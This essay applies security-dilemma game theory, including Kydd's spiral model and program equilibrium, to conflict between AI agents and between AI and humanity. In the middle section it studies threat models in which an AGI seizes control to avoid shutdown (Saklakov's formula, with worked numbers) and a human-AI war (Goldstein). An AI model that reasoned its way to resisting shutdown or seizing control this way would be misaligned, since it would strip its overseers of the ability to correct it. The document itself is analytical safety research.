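# Do security-dilemma models based on uncertain motives apply to interacting AI agents?

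## How rational fear of another's motives leads to conflict

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one party takes to make itself safer leave others less safe. Parties who only want to be left alone may then arm against each other and even fight. John Herz and Herbert Butterfield introduced the idea around 1950 with states in mind, since states have no government above them to enforce their promises. In the 1990s, political scientists began to model uncertainty about motives mathematically. In their models, conflict can follow even when each side reasons correctly, because neither can be sure what the other wants.

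The models' mathematics applies to any players that fit the assumptions, whether they are states, firms, militias or AI agents (software systems that pursue goals and act with some independence). Some of those assumptions look natural for governments but less natural for software that other parties may be able to examine. Tracing how the models get from two peaceful players to a fight helps show which assumptions matter.

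### The dilemma, and two readings of a buildup

The standard statement of the security dilemma is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) by the political scientist Robert Jervis, which contrasts life inside a state with life between states. Householders can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours, but a state that builds a navy to protect its shipping also gains the means to raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. He agrees that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but says the British tended to overlook the threat their own fleet posed to Germany's colonies and trade.

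Jervis explains the incentives with Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal for certain, and those who stayed get nothing. In the arms version, each side likes mutual disarmament best, then being the only one armed, then an arms race, and likes being unarmed while the other is armed least. Whether a player wants to cooperate therefore depends on whether it expects the other to cooperate, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

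Those expectations can cause trouble even when they are only mildly pessimistic. Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly, and that players can tolerate less of this fear when exploitation would hurt them more. In the stag hunt, a starving hunter will go for the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, but Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would have been in grave danger by then. Jervis also cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author recommended building after comparing three cases (Britain builds, Russia builds, both build), but did not mention the case in which neither builds.

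If a rival increases its arms, the deterrence reading is that it wants to expand, so concessions will encourage it and the right response is strength. The spiral reading is that the rival is afraid, and strength will confirm its fears. The two readings lead to opposite advice, yet the buildup may look the same under both. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral broadly, as any conflict that feeds on itself because each side's hostile behaviour draws more of it from the other. On his definition, the security dilemma is one source of spirals. Writing about American policy towards China and Russia, Glaser (2024) says in *Fear Factor* that the usual prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, but that with an insecure state the solution "is not so simple".

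Historical cases give some support to each reading. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström describe several in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). Britain approached Germany in a conciliatory spirit in 1912, and Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year, but Germany took a hard line and the race in battleships went on. In 1935 Germany seemed more accommodating and agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but Hitler was signing treaties he did not mean to keep. The test ban treaty of 1963, on the other hand, may have reflected sincere restraint on both sides.

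For a long time, the usual explanation of spirals between peaceful states was psychological. Jervis thought that spirals occur partly because the people caught in them do not understand them. There is good reason to suspect a mistake, because if both sides know that they are in a Stag Hunt, and know that the other knows it, it is hard to see why two rational governments could not simply refrain from arming. Glaser nevertheless argued in a 1997 article, *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, that the security dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation. A formal model can settle whether it does, at least for players who satisfy the model's assumptions.

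### Kydd's model

The political scientist Andrew Kydd supplied such a model in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, describe it as the first formal treatment, to their knowledge, of incomplete information in the security dilemma. Incomplete information means that a player does not know the other's type, or private characteristics. In Kydd's model, a player's type is its motive. A greedy player would attack or exploit the other for gain even if it were perfectly safe. A security-seeking player prefers to leave the other alone as long as the other does not threaten it.

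At the start of the game, chance independently assigns a motive to each of two players. Each player learns its own motive but not the other's. A player's prior is the probability it gives to the other being greedy before it receives any other evidence. Kydd assumes a common prior, meaning that the players start from the same probabilities and differ only because of evidence they later receive. He defends this assumption by arguing that it is difficult to see why greedy and security-seeking states should rationally draw different conclusions from the same public information, although they may do so for psychological reasons.

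Each player then receives a private message about the other's motive, which is wrong with probability e. Kydd assumes that e is below one half. This loses no generality, because a player who knew that a source was usually wrong would believe the opposite of what it reported. The message represents what a player learns from its own intelligence gathering, not something the other side sends, though Kydd notes that other explanations for the players' differing beliefs would also work. He also assumes that the two sides' errors are unrelated. That assumption will need to be re-examined for agents built on the same foundation model (a large trained model that underlies many separate agents).

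The messages divide the players again, into fearful and trusting. A player becomes fearful if its message suggests the other is greedy, and trusting if its message is reassuring. With two motives and two states of belief, there are four kinds of player, and each player is now unsure both what the other wants and what the other believes about its own motives. Beliefs about another's beliefs are called higher-order beliefs. Kydd includes them because the spiral depends on them. When a player sees the other arm, it has to consider whether a peaceful player in that position might have armed out of fear.

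In the first round, each player decides whether to build weapons. It can also attack, and in one variant of the equilibrium greedy and fearful players do. Each player then sees what the other did and revises its belief. In the second round, a player can only attack or hold back. Kydd leaves out building at that stage because weapons are worth having only if a war may follow, and no war can follow the last round. In repeated games of the kind Robert Axelrod made famous, players cooperate because they will meet again and can punish each other. In Kydd's two-round model, peace depends on what kind of player each thinks the other is, rather than on the prospect of later rounds.

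War between two security-seekers also requires a first-strike advantage, as Kydd points out. A calculation simpler than his shows why. Suppose a player loses nothing in peace, 10 in a war where it strikes first or at the same moment as the other, and 20 if the other catches it unprepared. If it strikes, it loses 10 for certain. If it holds back, its expected loss is 20 times the probability that the other strikes. Striking is therefore better once that probability exceeds one half. A larger first-strike advantage lowers this threshold, so less suspicion is enough to cause war. If the advantage disappears, so that a player loses 20 in war either way, the threshold rises to 1 and a security-seeker never gains by striking first, though fear might still lead it to build weapons.

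Kydd's main result is that escalation rationally provokes fear, even among unbiased players. This is a rational spiral, meaning escalation between security-seeking agents who each update correctly on the evidence they have. In the same equilibrium, suspicion can also fall, because a trusting security-seeker does not build and the other side sees this. The first moves therefore tend to make some pairs more suspicious and others more trusting.

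### A worked example

In a simplified numerical version of the model, the prior probability that an agent is greedy is 0.2 and the error rate e is 0.3. A security-seeking agent arms in round one if it thinks the other agent is greedy with probability above 0.3, and strikes in round two if that probability is above 0.5. Greedy agents always arm, so an agent that stays unarmed reveals that it is a security-seeker.

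Consider a security-seeking agent that receives an alarming message. Greedy opponents produce such a message with probability 0.7 and make up 0.2 of the population, which gives 0.14. Security-seeking opponents produce it with probability 0.3 and make up 0.8, which gives 0.24. The second kind is a false alarm, evidence that wrongly suggests a security-seeking agent is greedy. By Bayes' rule, which is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the agent's belief in greed becomes

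0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) = 0.37.

This is above 0.3, so the agent arms. It then looks at what the other has done. If the other has armed too, there are two possible reasons. It may be greedy, in which case it was certain to arm. Or it may be a security-seeker that had a false alarm of its own, which happens with probability 0.3. The belief rises to

0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24 × 0.3) = 0.66.

This is above 0.5, so the agent strikes. The full set of cases for a security-seeker is as follows.

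| Message received | Belief in greed | Round one | Belief if the other arms | Belief if the other stays unarmed | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 0.37 | Arms | 0.66 | 0 | Strikes only if the other armed |
| Reassuring | 0.10 | Stays unarmed | 0.26 | 0 | Holds back |

Two security-seekers fight when both have false alarms. The errors are independent, so this happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of their meetings. In 42%, only one has a false alarm and arms. The other stays unarmed, which calms the first, and the meeting ends in peace. In the remaining 49%, neither arms.

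Even a perfectly calibrated security-seeking agent attacks 9% of the security-seekers it meets, so better judgement in this sense would not prevent those attacks. An agent is well-calibrated if about 30% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 30% turn out true, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose the agent meets 200 greedy agents and 800 security-seekers. It receives 380 alarming messages, 140 of them about greedy agents. After each message, it gives a probability of 0.37 that the opponent is greedy, which matches the actual share of 140 out of 380. Of these 380 opponents, 212 then arm: all 140 greedy agents and 72 frightened security-seekers. The agent now raises its probability to 0.66, which again matches the actual share of 140 out of 212. It attacks the 72 security-seekers, who make up 9% of the 800.

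The agent would not do better by ignoring its beliefs, either. With the war costs given above, striking in all 212 cases costs 2,120. Holding back in all of them would cost at least 2,800, because the 140 greedy opponents would attack at a cost of 20 each, and more if the frightened ones attacked as well. In the same 1,000 meetings, 60 greedy agents send a reassuring message and find the agent unarmed and unwilling to strike, so it is not especially quick to strike. Calibration applies to the whole group of cases that look alike to the agent, and the agent has no evidence that would separate the 72 mistakes from the rest of that group. Making fewer mistakes would require better evidence or different payoffs.

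Treating the thresholds as fixed understates the risk of conflict. In round two, an agent worries that the other will strike, and a frightened security-seeker may do so even though it isn't greedy. If an agent thinks that a quarter of security-seekers in the other's position would strike, then with the costs above, the probability of greed at which striking becomes worthwhile falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Fear that the other is afraid lowers the threshold for arming in round one in the same way. A security-seeker that has received a reassuring message puts the probability that the other is greedy at only 0.10, but it should expect to meet an armed opponent with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.37. If it applied its threshold of 0.3 to that figure, it would arm as well.

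Then everybody arms, and agents can no longer infer motive from arming. Whether they fight depends on what they expect of each other. If fearful security-seekers expect others like them to hold back, a fearful agent puts the chance of an attack at 0.37, which gives it no reason to strike, and two security-seekers never fight. If they expect others like them to strike, the fearful agent puts that chance at 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.3 = 0.56 and strikes first. A fight then breaks out whenever at least one of the two has had a false alarm, which happens in 51% of meetings between security-seekers. Both outcomes are consistent with correct updating, so the 9% is best treated as a baseline for comparing cases rather than an estimate of anything in the world.

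### When restraint works as a signal

In the example, an unarmed agent earns complete trust because greedy agents never stay unarmed. Restraint is therefore a costly signal, an act that reveals motive because a greedy agent would lose too much by imitating it. When a greedy agent faces a security-seeker, there is a 70% chance that the security-seeker has correctly identified it and will strike first if it arms. The greedy agent could eliminate that risk by staying unarmed in round one, so the example works only if weapons are valuable enough to a greedy agent that it arms anyway. If they are worth less, some greedy agents will hide their motives by staying unarmed, and being unarmed will no longer prove that an agent is safe.

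Kydd makes the same point about concessions in general. If a concession has no military importance, an aggressive state will make it too, so it doesn't show that a state is peaceful. If it has great military importance, a state that only wants security will find it too dangerous to make. A persuasive signal therefore carries a moderate risk. Kaiser Wilhelm II took little military risk when he told a *Daily Telegraph* reporter that Germany was building its navy against the Japanese. In Kydd's account, the claim only worsened relations with Britain.

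Kydd describes a second equilibrium in which even fearful security-seekers refrain from building arms. In the numerical example, this would remove the spiral altogether, because only greedy agents would arm and two security-seekers would never fight. However, an agent that received an alarming message would have to stay unarmed while believing there is a 37% chance that its opponent is greedy. Kydd finds that weak states, and states that would lose a great deal from arms races and wars, are the most likely to accept this risk. One possible explanation is that extra weapons do little for a weak player, while a frightened opponent is a serious danger to it, so it gains more from reassuring its opponent than from arming.

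Kydd developed the argument in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. As Acharya and Ramsay summarise it, states in the book differ in how much they want to revise the status quo, and the level of trust between them varies. Trustworthy states can often distinguish themselves from untrustworthy ones. Over several steps, rational states can use costly gestures to reduce even very high initial distrust to a manageable level. This is much more hopeful than the 1997 spiral alone. Players reason correctly in both cases, but the results differ because they depend on whether a suitably costly gesture is available before someone attacks.

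### Rare aggressors, and what talk can do

In Kydd's model, a small enough share of greedy players does not lead security-seekers to arm. With the numbers used above, if fewer than about 15.5% of agents are greedy, a security-seeker's belief that the other agent is greedy stays below 0.3 even after an alarming message, so it does not arm. Baliga and Sjöström show that this result depends on there being only two motives. In their model, a player's type is its propensity to arm, which varies continuously from a few players who arm whatever the other does to players who arm only if they are virtually sure that the other will.

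Suppose 1% of players always arm, and another 2% are nervous enough to arm at a 1% risk of facing an armed opponent. The risk then rises to 3%, so everyone who would arm at a 3% risk does so too. If, at every level of risk below certainty, the share of players who would arm is larger than the risk itself, this process stops only when everyone has armed. Baliga and Sjöström call the corresponding requirement on the distribution of player types a multiplier condition. When it holds, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium without communication, however rare true aggressors are.

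Talk can prevent this kind of arms race, even though every player wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a motive to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström explain why using three types of player. A very tough player always arms, a normal player arms only if it is almost sure that the other will, and a fairly tough player, who falls between them, wants to do whatever the other does. Each player can send a dovish or a hawkish message before choosing whether to arm. The dovish message gives the best chance that the other stays unarmed but leaves some doubt about what it will do. The hawkish message removes that doubt but makes the other more likely to arm. Very tough and normal players send the dovish message because they care mostly about keeping the other unarmed. Fairly tough players send the hawkish one because they care most about correctly predicting the other's choice. The messages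 are therefore informative, even though they have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. If players who always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which talk reduces the probability of an arms race from one to nearly zero.

This result shows only what is possible, because there are always other equilibria in which the players ignore what they hear. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk does not solve the problem when a faulty warning system may set off an attack by accident, or when the first-strike advantage is so large that players would strike even an opponent they expected to hold back. Acharya and Ramsay find that when players are unsure about the military situation itself, doubts about higher-order beliefs can prevent cooperation, and talk often fails to restore it. Talk works very well when aggressors are rare, but in the worked example they are much more common, with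 one agent in five being greedy.

### Is the set-up too narrow?

Glaser's book *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) is also based on the distinction between greedy and security-seeking states. In 2011, James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on why states fail to reach bargains that would avoid war, published a comment on the book titled "Two States, Two Types, Two Actions". The title lists the book's simplifications, which the example above shares.

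The easiest assumption to criticize is that states are either greedy or security-seeking. According to a summary published by George Washington University, Glaser's theory distinguishes the two types "for simplicity". Glaser's earlier article, *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), argues that the spiral and deterrence models overlook some kinds of adversary, above all states that are both greedy and insecure. Threats frighten such a state and concessions may tempt it, so neither model's standard advice suits it. Baliga and Sjöström's result suggests that assuming only two types can also understate the danger, since a few aggressors who would be harmless in a world of two types can start a general arms race when there are many nervous types in between.

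The model also limits each agent to two actions, arming or refraining, so an agent cannot offer a limited concession, propose a division of whatever is at stake, or pay for a guarantee. Adding such options would change the odds of a spiral without removing its cause. According to a later survey (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power, and a security-seeker without assurance of lasting peace may still attack for fear that the other will strike first. The restriction to two players leaves out allies, mediators and third parties who would profit from a quarrel, and it is hard to say in general whether they would make conflict more or less likely.

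I think the objection is a good reason not to take any number from such a model literally. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the mechanism, which still operates in models with more types of player and more opportunity for them to talk.

### The assumptions that carry the result

The rational spiral in the worked example depends on five assumptions, and each enters the calculation at a definite place.

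- Types are unverifiable. An agent has a noisy message and the other's behaviour to go on, and nothing else. If a security-seeker could prove its motive, the belief of 0.37 would drop to zero before anyone armed.
- The agents share a common prior. Both start from 0.2, and each takes for granted that the other does. The step from 0.37 to 0.66 uses this, because the agent works out how often a peaceful opponent would arm by assuming that the opponent reasons from the same starting point.
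- There are two motives. An armed opponent is either greedy or a frightened security-seeker, and an unarmed one can only be a security-seeker.
- Probing is costly. Probing means spending resources to learn another agent's type by testing, simulating or inspecting it. The example allows one message with an error rate of 0.3 and no second look, as if anything further cost more than it was worth.
- Updating is correct. Each agent applies Bayes' rule without bias and knows how reliable its message is. This is a generous assumption about governments. It makes the 9% harder to dismiss, since no improvement in the agents' reasoning would remove it.

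## Three views on whether the model carries over to AI agents

Writers on AI and conflict hold three views about these assumptions, although most of them started from another model of war. The first is that the assumptions hold for AI systems at least as well as they do for states. The second is that AI agents could escape the dilemma, because they could reveal their motives and bind themselves in ways that governments cannot. A third group expects some of the assumptions to fail without bringing peace, because conflict has other causes.

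The other model comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. Either the sides have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it, or they cannot credibly commit to keeping a settlement. But Kydd's two security-seekers have nothing to divide, so arguments that start from Fearon's model need some adapting before they apply to rational spirals.

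### The case that the assumptions hold, perhaps more strongly

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's approach to a possible war between humanity and artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses the term to mean AI systems with roughly human-level power, the ability to reason strategically, and goals that conflict with humanity's. He argues that war with such systems is relatively likely even if both sides act rationally.

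Suppose each side has an even chance of winning everything in a war that would destroy 20% of the total. Each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4. But suppose one side puts its own chance of winning at 70% and the other puts its own at 60%. They will then insist on at least 0.56 and 0.48, which add up to 1.04, more than the total, so no bargain is possible.

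Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems are unusually likely to disagree in this way. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of winning a war from a score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI ability). Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, and one might be over access to information rather than territory. Designers also cannot read the plans of the AI systems they train, and those systems may behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. Goldstein acknowledges that none of this would matter if both sides were equally unsure and reached the same estimate, but he expects them to analyse evidence differently. He also expects many humans to be overconfident because they will not take AI systems seriously as agents, and he thinks bluffing may be more effective when capabilities are hard to measure.

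This argument concerns humans facing AI, and it is about the odds of winning rather than motives. Parts of it do not apply when both parties are AI agents. Two software agents are open to similar kinds of attack and act at similar speeds, and human overconfidence matters less. The weak benchmarks, the lack of a track record and the difficulty of interpreting a trained system remain. The last extends most easily to motives, because an agent that cannot work out another's plans by examining it will also struggle to work out its motives. Whether two AI agents would analyse evidence differently depends on how similar their training was.

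Goldstein also describes a cause of war that doesn't require hidden information. If AI systems keep improving, humanity may have reason to fight while it can still win, because a stronger AI could go back on today's bargain. Suppose there is one unit to share now and another later, and that a war now would decide who gets both and destroy 20% of them. A side with a 90% chance of winning now expects 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 units from fighting. If it waits and its chance falls to 10%, the other side could expect 0.72 from a later war over the second unit, and so will leave it at most 0.28. Even if the other side gives up the whole first unit, the declining side gets only 1.28 by waiting, so it fights. If its chance fell only from 70% to 30%, the two sides could still reach a deal. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in ability. Between AI agents, the danger would come from uneven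 improvement. An agent that expects its rival to receive a much better model next month is in the position of the declining side, whereas the odds don't change if both agents improve together.

Goldstein also argues that a war between humans and AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies have often relied on conspicuous lines that both sides can respect, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians, but AI systems may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for the AI systems sparing theirs. This argument applies poorly to conflict between two AI agents, because they have the same kinds of things to lose, such as data centres and running copies, and so could more easily find limits that protect both. However, Goldstein suggests that AI systems with very different architectures might find it hard to coordinate. He sees this as a possible safeguard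 for humanity, but it could also make disputes among such systems harder to settle.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, presents a confrontation between an AGI and a human authority explicitly as a security dilemma. In his model, the AGI earns a fixed reward in every period it runs, which can be set at 1, and the humans shut it down with probability p per period. It can instead pay a one-off cost C to seize control, which always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown. The AGI discounts future rewards by a factor γ per period, so a γ close to 1 means that it is patient. Seizing control is worthwhile if

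C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The first term is the value of running undisturbed from the next period on, and the second is the value of staying under human control. With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the AGI would give up as much as 48.75 periods' worth of reward to be safe from shutdown.

The humans choose between trusting the AGI and shutting it down first. Saklakov concludes that peace can be stable if the AGI would lose by seizing control, but not otherwise. However, he assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, so the humans in his model strike an AGI they know to be dangerous. In a rational spiral, players strike because they are unsure whether the other side is dangerous.

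The formula nevertheless contains something close to Kydd's mechanism. If the risk of shutdown is zero, the threshold on the right-hand side is −1, so the AGI never seizes control. The agent that Saklakov calls misaligned is therefore security-seeking in Kydd's terms, since it seizes control only because others may switch it off. Small changes in that risk can change its decision. If seizing control lowers its payoff by 60, the AGI cooperates when the risk is 1%, but at 2% the threshold rises to about 65 and it seizes control. Humans who become more likely to shut down an AGI out of caution could therefore provoke the takeover they fear. Saklakov's formal results leave out this feedback because he keeps the shutdown risk, p, fixed, though he notes that expecting an attack would strengthen the AGI's incentive to seize control.

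The same reasoning could apply to two AI agents that can shut each other down. Neither could be sure that an attack would succeed, which makes attacking less attractive than in Saklakov's model. But each would have to estimate the other's incentives, which brings back the uncertainty he leaves out. For a world with several AGIs, he only conjectures that a single one with nothing to lose from seizing power could destabilise all the others.

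*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses conflict between AI agents. It defines conflict as any outcome, among parties whose interests partly diverge, that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. This includes failed negotiations as well as wars. An agent that does not know how much another values a deal must weigh the gain from demanding more against the risk of refusal, and will sometimes demand too much. Because this problem comes from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability, the report concludes that general progress in AI may not solve it. More capable agents may still have good reasons to withhold information.

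AI agents may also have reasons to mislead each other. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Wellman of spoofing, in which a trader places orders to give others a false picture of the market. Spoofers could adapt to evade detectors as these improved, but the disguise made their spoofing less effective. Such detection does not catch every cheat, but it makes honest behaviour harder to imitate, as a costly signal requires.

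Their evidence about how AI agents behave is less helpful here. In GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models manage shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, even the most advanced models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, and greed or poor planning could cause a collapse as easily as fear of what the others want.

### The case that AI agents could escape the dilemma

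Allan Dafoe, introduced in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. That he named the hypothesis does not mean he endorses it. Some of the most careful statements of the case for it come from researchers who also give reasons why it might fail.

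Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni on reducing conflict between AGIs, describes how such cooperation might work. An AI agent could let others examine copies of it until they were satisfied they understood its commitments, which a government cannot do with its cabinet. If a full examination would expose a weakness, the agents could have their copies inspect each other and report only what they needed for a bargain. If the same method worked for motives, it would stop the spiral in the worked example at the start.

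Agents that could make binding commitments might not need to know each other's motives. Clifton suggests that two AGIs could make a treaty credible by building a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty's terms. In the worked example, suppose each agent could accept a binding rule against attacking that took effect only if both accepted it. Two security-seekers would have no reason to refuse, and once they accepted, they would never fight, even if both had received false alarms. A greedy agent would either accept and become harmless, or refuse and reveal that it was greedy.

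Binding commitments would also deal with the power shift described above. The rising side could promise the declining side 1.5 of the 2 units, which is more than the 1.44 the declining side expects from war. The rising side would keep 0.5, which is more than the 0.16 it expects from a war now.

Hammond and colleagues add that an AI system could commit to erasing private information after using it, while people and organisations cannot reliably forget. Other agents could also run a system's code on many inputs to see what it would do. In theory, programs that read each other's code before acting can sustain cooperation that would otherwise need an outside enforcer (a "program equilibrium").

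The strongest support for this view is a theoretical result by DiGiovanni and Clifton. As Clifton summarises it, agents always have an efficient equilibrium available if they can make binding commitments and can disclose information on condition that the other side commits to a particular agreement. The result does not show whether real systems will have these abilities. Hammond and colleagues describe many of the findings on commitment and transparency as still very much theoretical, and in 2025 they wrote that mutual code-reading had yet to find practical applications.

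### The case that other causes of conflict remain

Clifton extends Fearon's explanations into a list of ways rational agents can end up in conflict. The table gives the main causes and how far Clifton thinks disclosure and commitment would help.

| Cause of conflict | Example | Effect of full disclosure and binding commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that an agent cannot or will not disclose | A country attacks because it thinks its opponent will probably give in | Could remove the problem |
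| Inability to commit to a peaceful settlement | A country attacks before its rival becomes stronger | Could remove the problem |
| Miscoordination | Two agents have committed to demands that add up to more than there is to share | Do not remove the problem, and may make it worse |
| Preferences that favour conflict | An agent wants to harm another for its own sake | Do not remove the preferences |

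Clifton calls a conflict costly if there is another outcome that all the agents would prefer. Clifton argues informally that private information, commitment problems and miscoordination account for all costly conflict between rational agents, apart from a few implausible cases. Fearon's list leaves out miscoordination because, as Clifton reads him, he assumes that the parties will settle on an efficient equilibrium if one exists. The last row of the table covers agents that do not find conflict costly, as well as milder cases in which agents' preferences make the other problems worse.

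A rational spiral requires that motives are hidden and that a frightened player cannot bind itself not to strike. If AI agents could fully disclose their motives or bind themselves, Kydd's model would no longer describe them. Miscoordination could still lead them to fight, even if they knew everything about each other's motives and strength.

Suppose two such agents have to divide 100 units. Each must commit to demanding either 70 or 30 before seeing the other's demand, and if both demand 70, they fight and get nothing. Demanding 30 always yields 30. Demanding 70 yields 70 if the other agent demands 30, so it is the better choice when the other agent is more than 3/7 (about 43%) likely to demand 30. In a population where the two demands do equally well, 57% of agents demand 70 and about a third of meetings end in a fight. These fights can occur even if the agents have no hidden motives and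 are perfectly calibrated about how often others demand 70, because once both have committed to 70, neither can back down.

Clifton suggests that agents could commit in layers, so that if their first commitments clash, they move on to another bargaining process. Without such a fallback, a firm commitment can be dangerous even when nobody wants to carry it out. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It worked as a deterrent partly because it would be hard to stop, but that also left little chance to correct a mistake.

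A partial improvement in these abilities might be worse than none. Clifton argues that if commitments become somewhat more credible, agents may commit to carrying out threats more often, and total losses from conflict may rise. Clifton bases this on internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, but the essay does not set out that modelling, so the claim is better treated as a possibility than as a finding.

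Clifton also doubts that AI agents would have full powers of disclosure and commitment when they first needed them. If several AI systems were becoming powerful at about the same time, agents that could not inspect each other might need to redesign themselves or build more transparent successors, and an agent that took the time to do this could fall behind its rivals. Early systems might also be able to start destructive conflicts before they could inspect an opponent or design a successor. Another barrier is computational, and it might never go away. An agent's willingness to fight could depend on so much that the only way to discover it would be to run computationally demanding simulations of what the agent would do in different situations. It might also be hard to verify that what an agent disclosed was true.

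The early barrier is a kind of security dilemma. Working on transparency is safe if the other agent does the same, but dangerous if the other agent uses the time to get ahead. Two security-seekers that would be at peace if both were transparent might therefore never risk becoming so. Clifton presents all of these as ways conflict could happen and does not estimate how likely they are.

### Where the views part

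The disagreement is less sharp than the division into three views might suggest. Clifton co-wrote both the result on conditional disclosure and the report by Hammond and colleagues, and also raised several reasons for doubt. The remaining dispute is largely about what AI agents will be like and what they will be able to find out about each other.

Verification matters most because both ways of escaping the dilemma, proving one's motives and making commitments, depend on it. An agent can prove its motives only if others can inspect it, and a commitment reassures others only if they can check that it binds. Goldstein's argument assumes that AI systems are hard to interpret. If they became easier to interpret, his case for information failures would be weaker, and so would any extension of it to motives.

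Even where agents can verify motives, they may not think it worth the effort. Saklakov cites results showing that planning under partial information is intractable in the worst case, and argues that checking an AGI's incentives in advance could be at least as hard. But worst-case results are limited evidence about typical cases, and Saklakov accepts that real problems often have structure that makes them easier. Being able to run software repeatedly before relying on it may also make verification easier. Agents in the worked example depend on a single noisy message, but they would not have to if informative tests were easy to run.

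The assumption of a common prior is also in doubt. Goldstein gives a reason for humans and AI systems to draw different conclusions from the same evidence, but it applies to two AI agents only if their training has left them with different starting points or ways of reasoning. There is some reason to expect such differences, since Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating agent trained against too narrow a range of opponents could become catastrophically overconfident in high-stakes settings.

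The writers also consider different motives. Saklakov's AGI attacks only to avoid shutdown, so reassurance could work on it. The AI systems in Goldstein's bargaining model want a larger share and might accept a good enough offer. Clifton thinks that selecting agents for beating their opponents, rather than for doing well in absolute terms, could produce spite, and a spiteful agent might respond to neither reassurance nor offers.

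Cases where agents share a foundation model could support either side of the argument. Hammond and colleagues note that such agents may find it easier to reason about one another. An agent might also hold back because it expects a near-copy to make the same choice it does. But Kydd assumes that the two players' errors are unrelated, and a flaw in the shared model could cause false alarms in both agents. A frightened player would then have much less reason to hope that the other is calm.

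## Whether an agent can prove its intentions by opening its code

The governments in Kydd's model have no way to show each other what they want. Software agents may have a better chance, because one agent can give another its code. The theory of programs that read each other grew out of a simpler problem than the security dilemma, which was how to get two players to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Its main results concern what a program will do rather than what an agent wants, but two security-seekers may be able to avoid a spiral without proving their motives to each other.

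### Programs that cooperate after reading each other

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. Defecting scores one point more whatever the other player does, so two rational players who choose separately end up with nothing. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version in which each player instead submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it acts.

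One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither player has a reason to switch, and the pair is a program equilibrium. But as Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

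In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the test for identical code with a search for a proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that will defect, so no program can exploit it.

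Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will, which looks circular, but both searches succeed because of Löb's theorem. According to this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true given a proof of it, the system can also prove the statement itself. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the theorem as a strengthening of the self-reference behind Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

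If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate. The formal system can prove this if-then statement from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Both searches then find the proof, and both programs cooperate. Real programs have to stop searching eventually, but the argument still works if they check all proofs up to a large enough length. The two FairBots can also be written in different programming languages.

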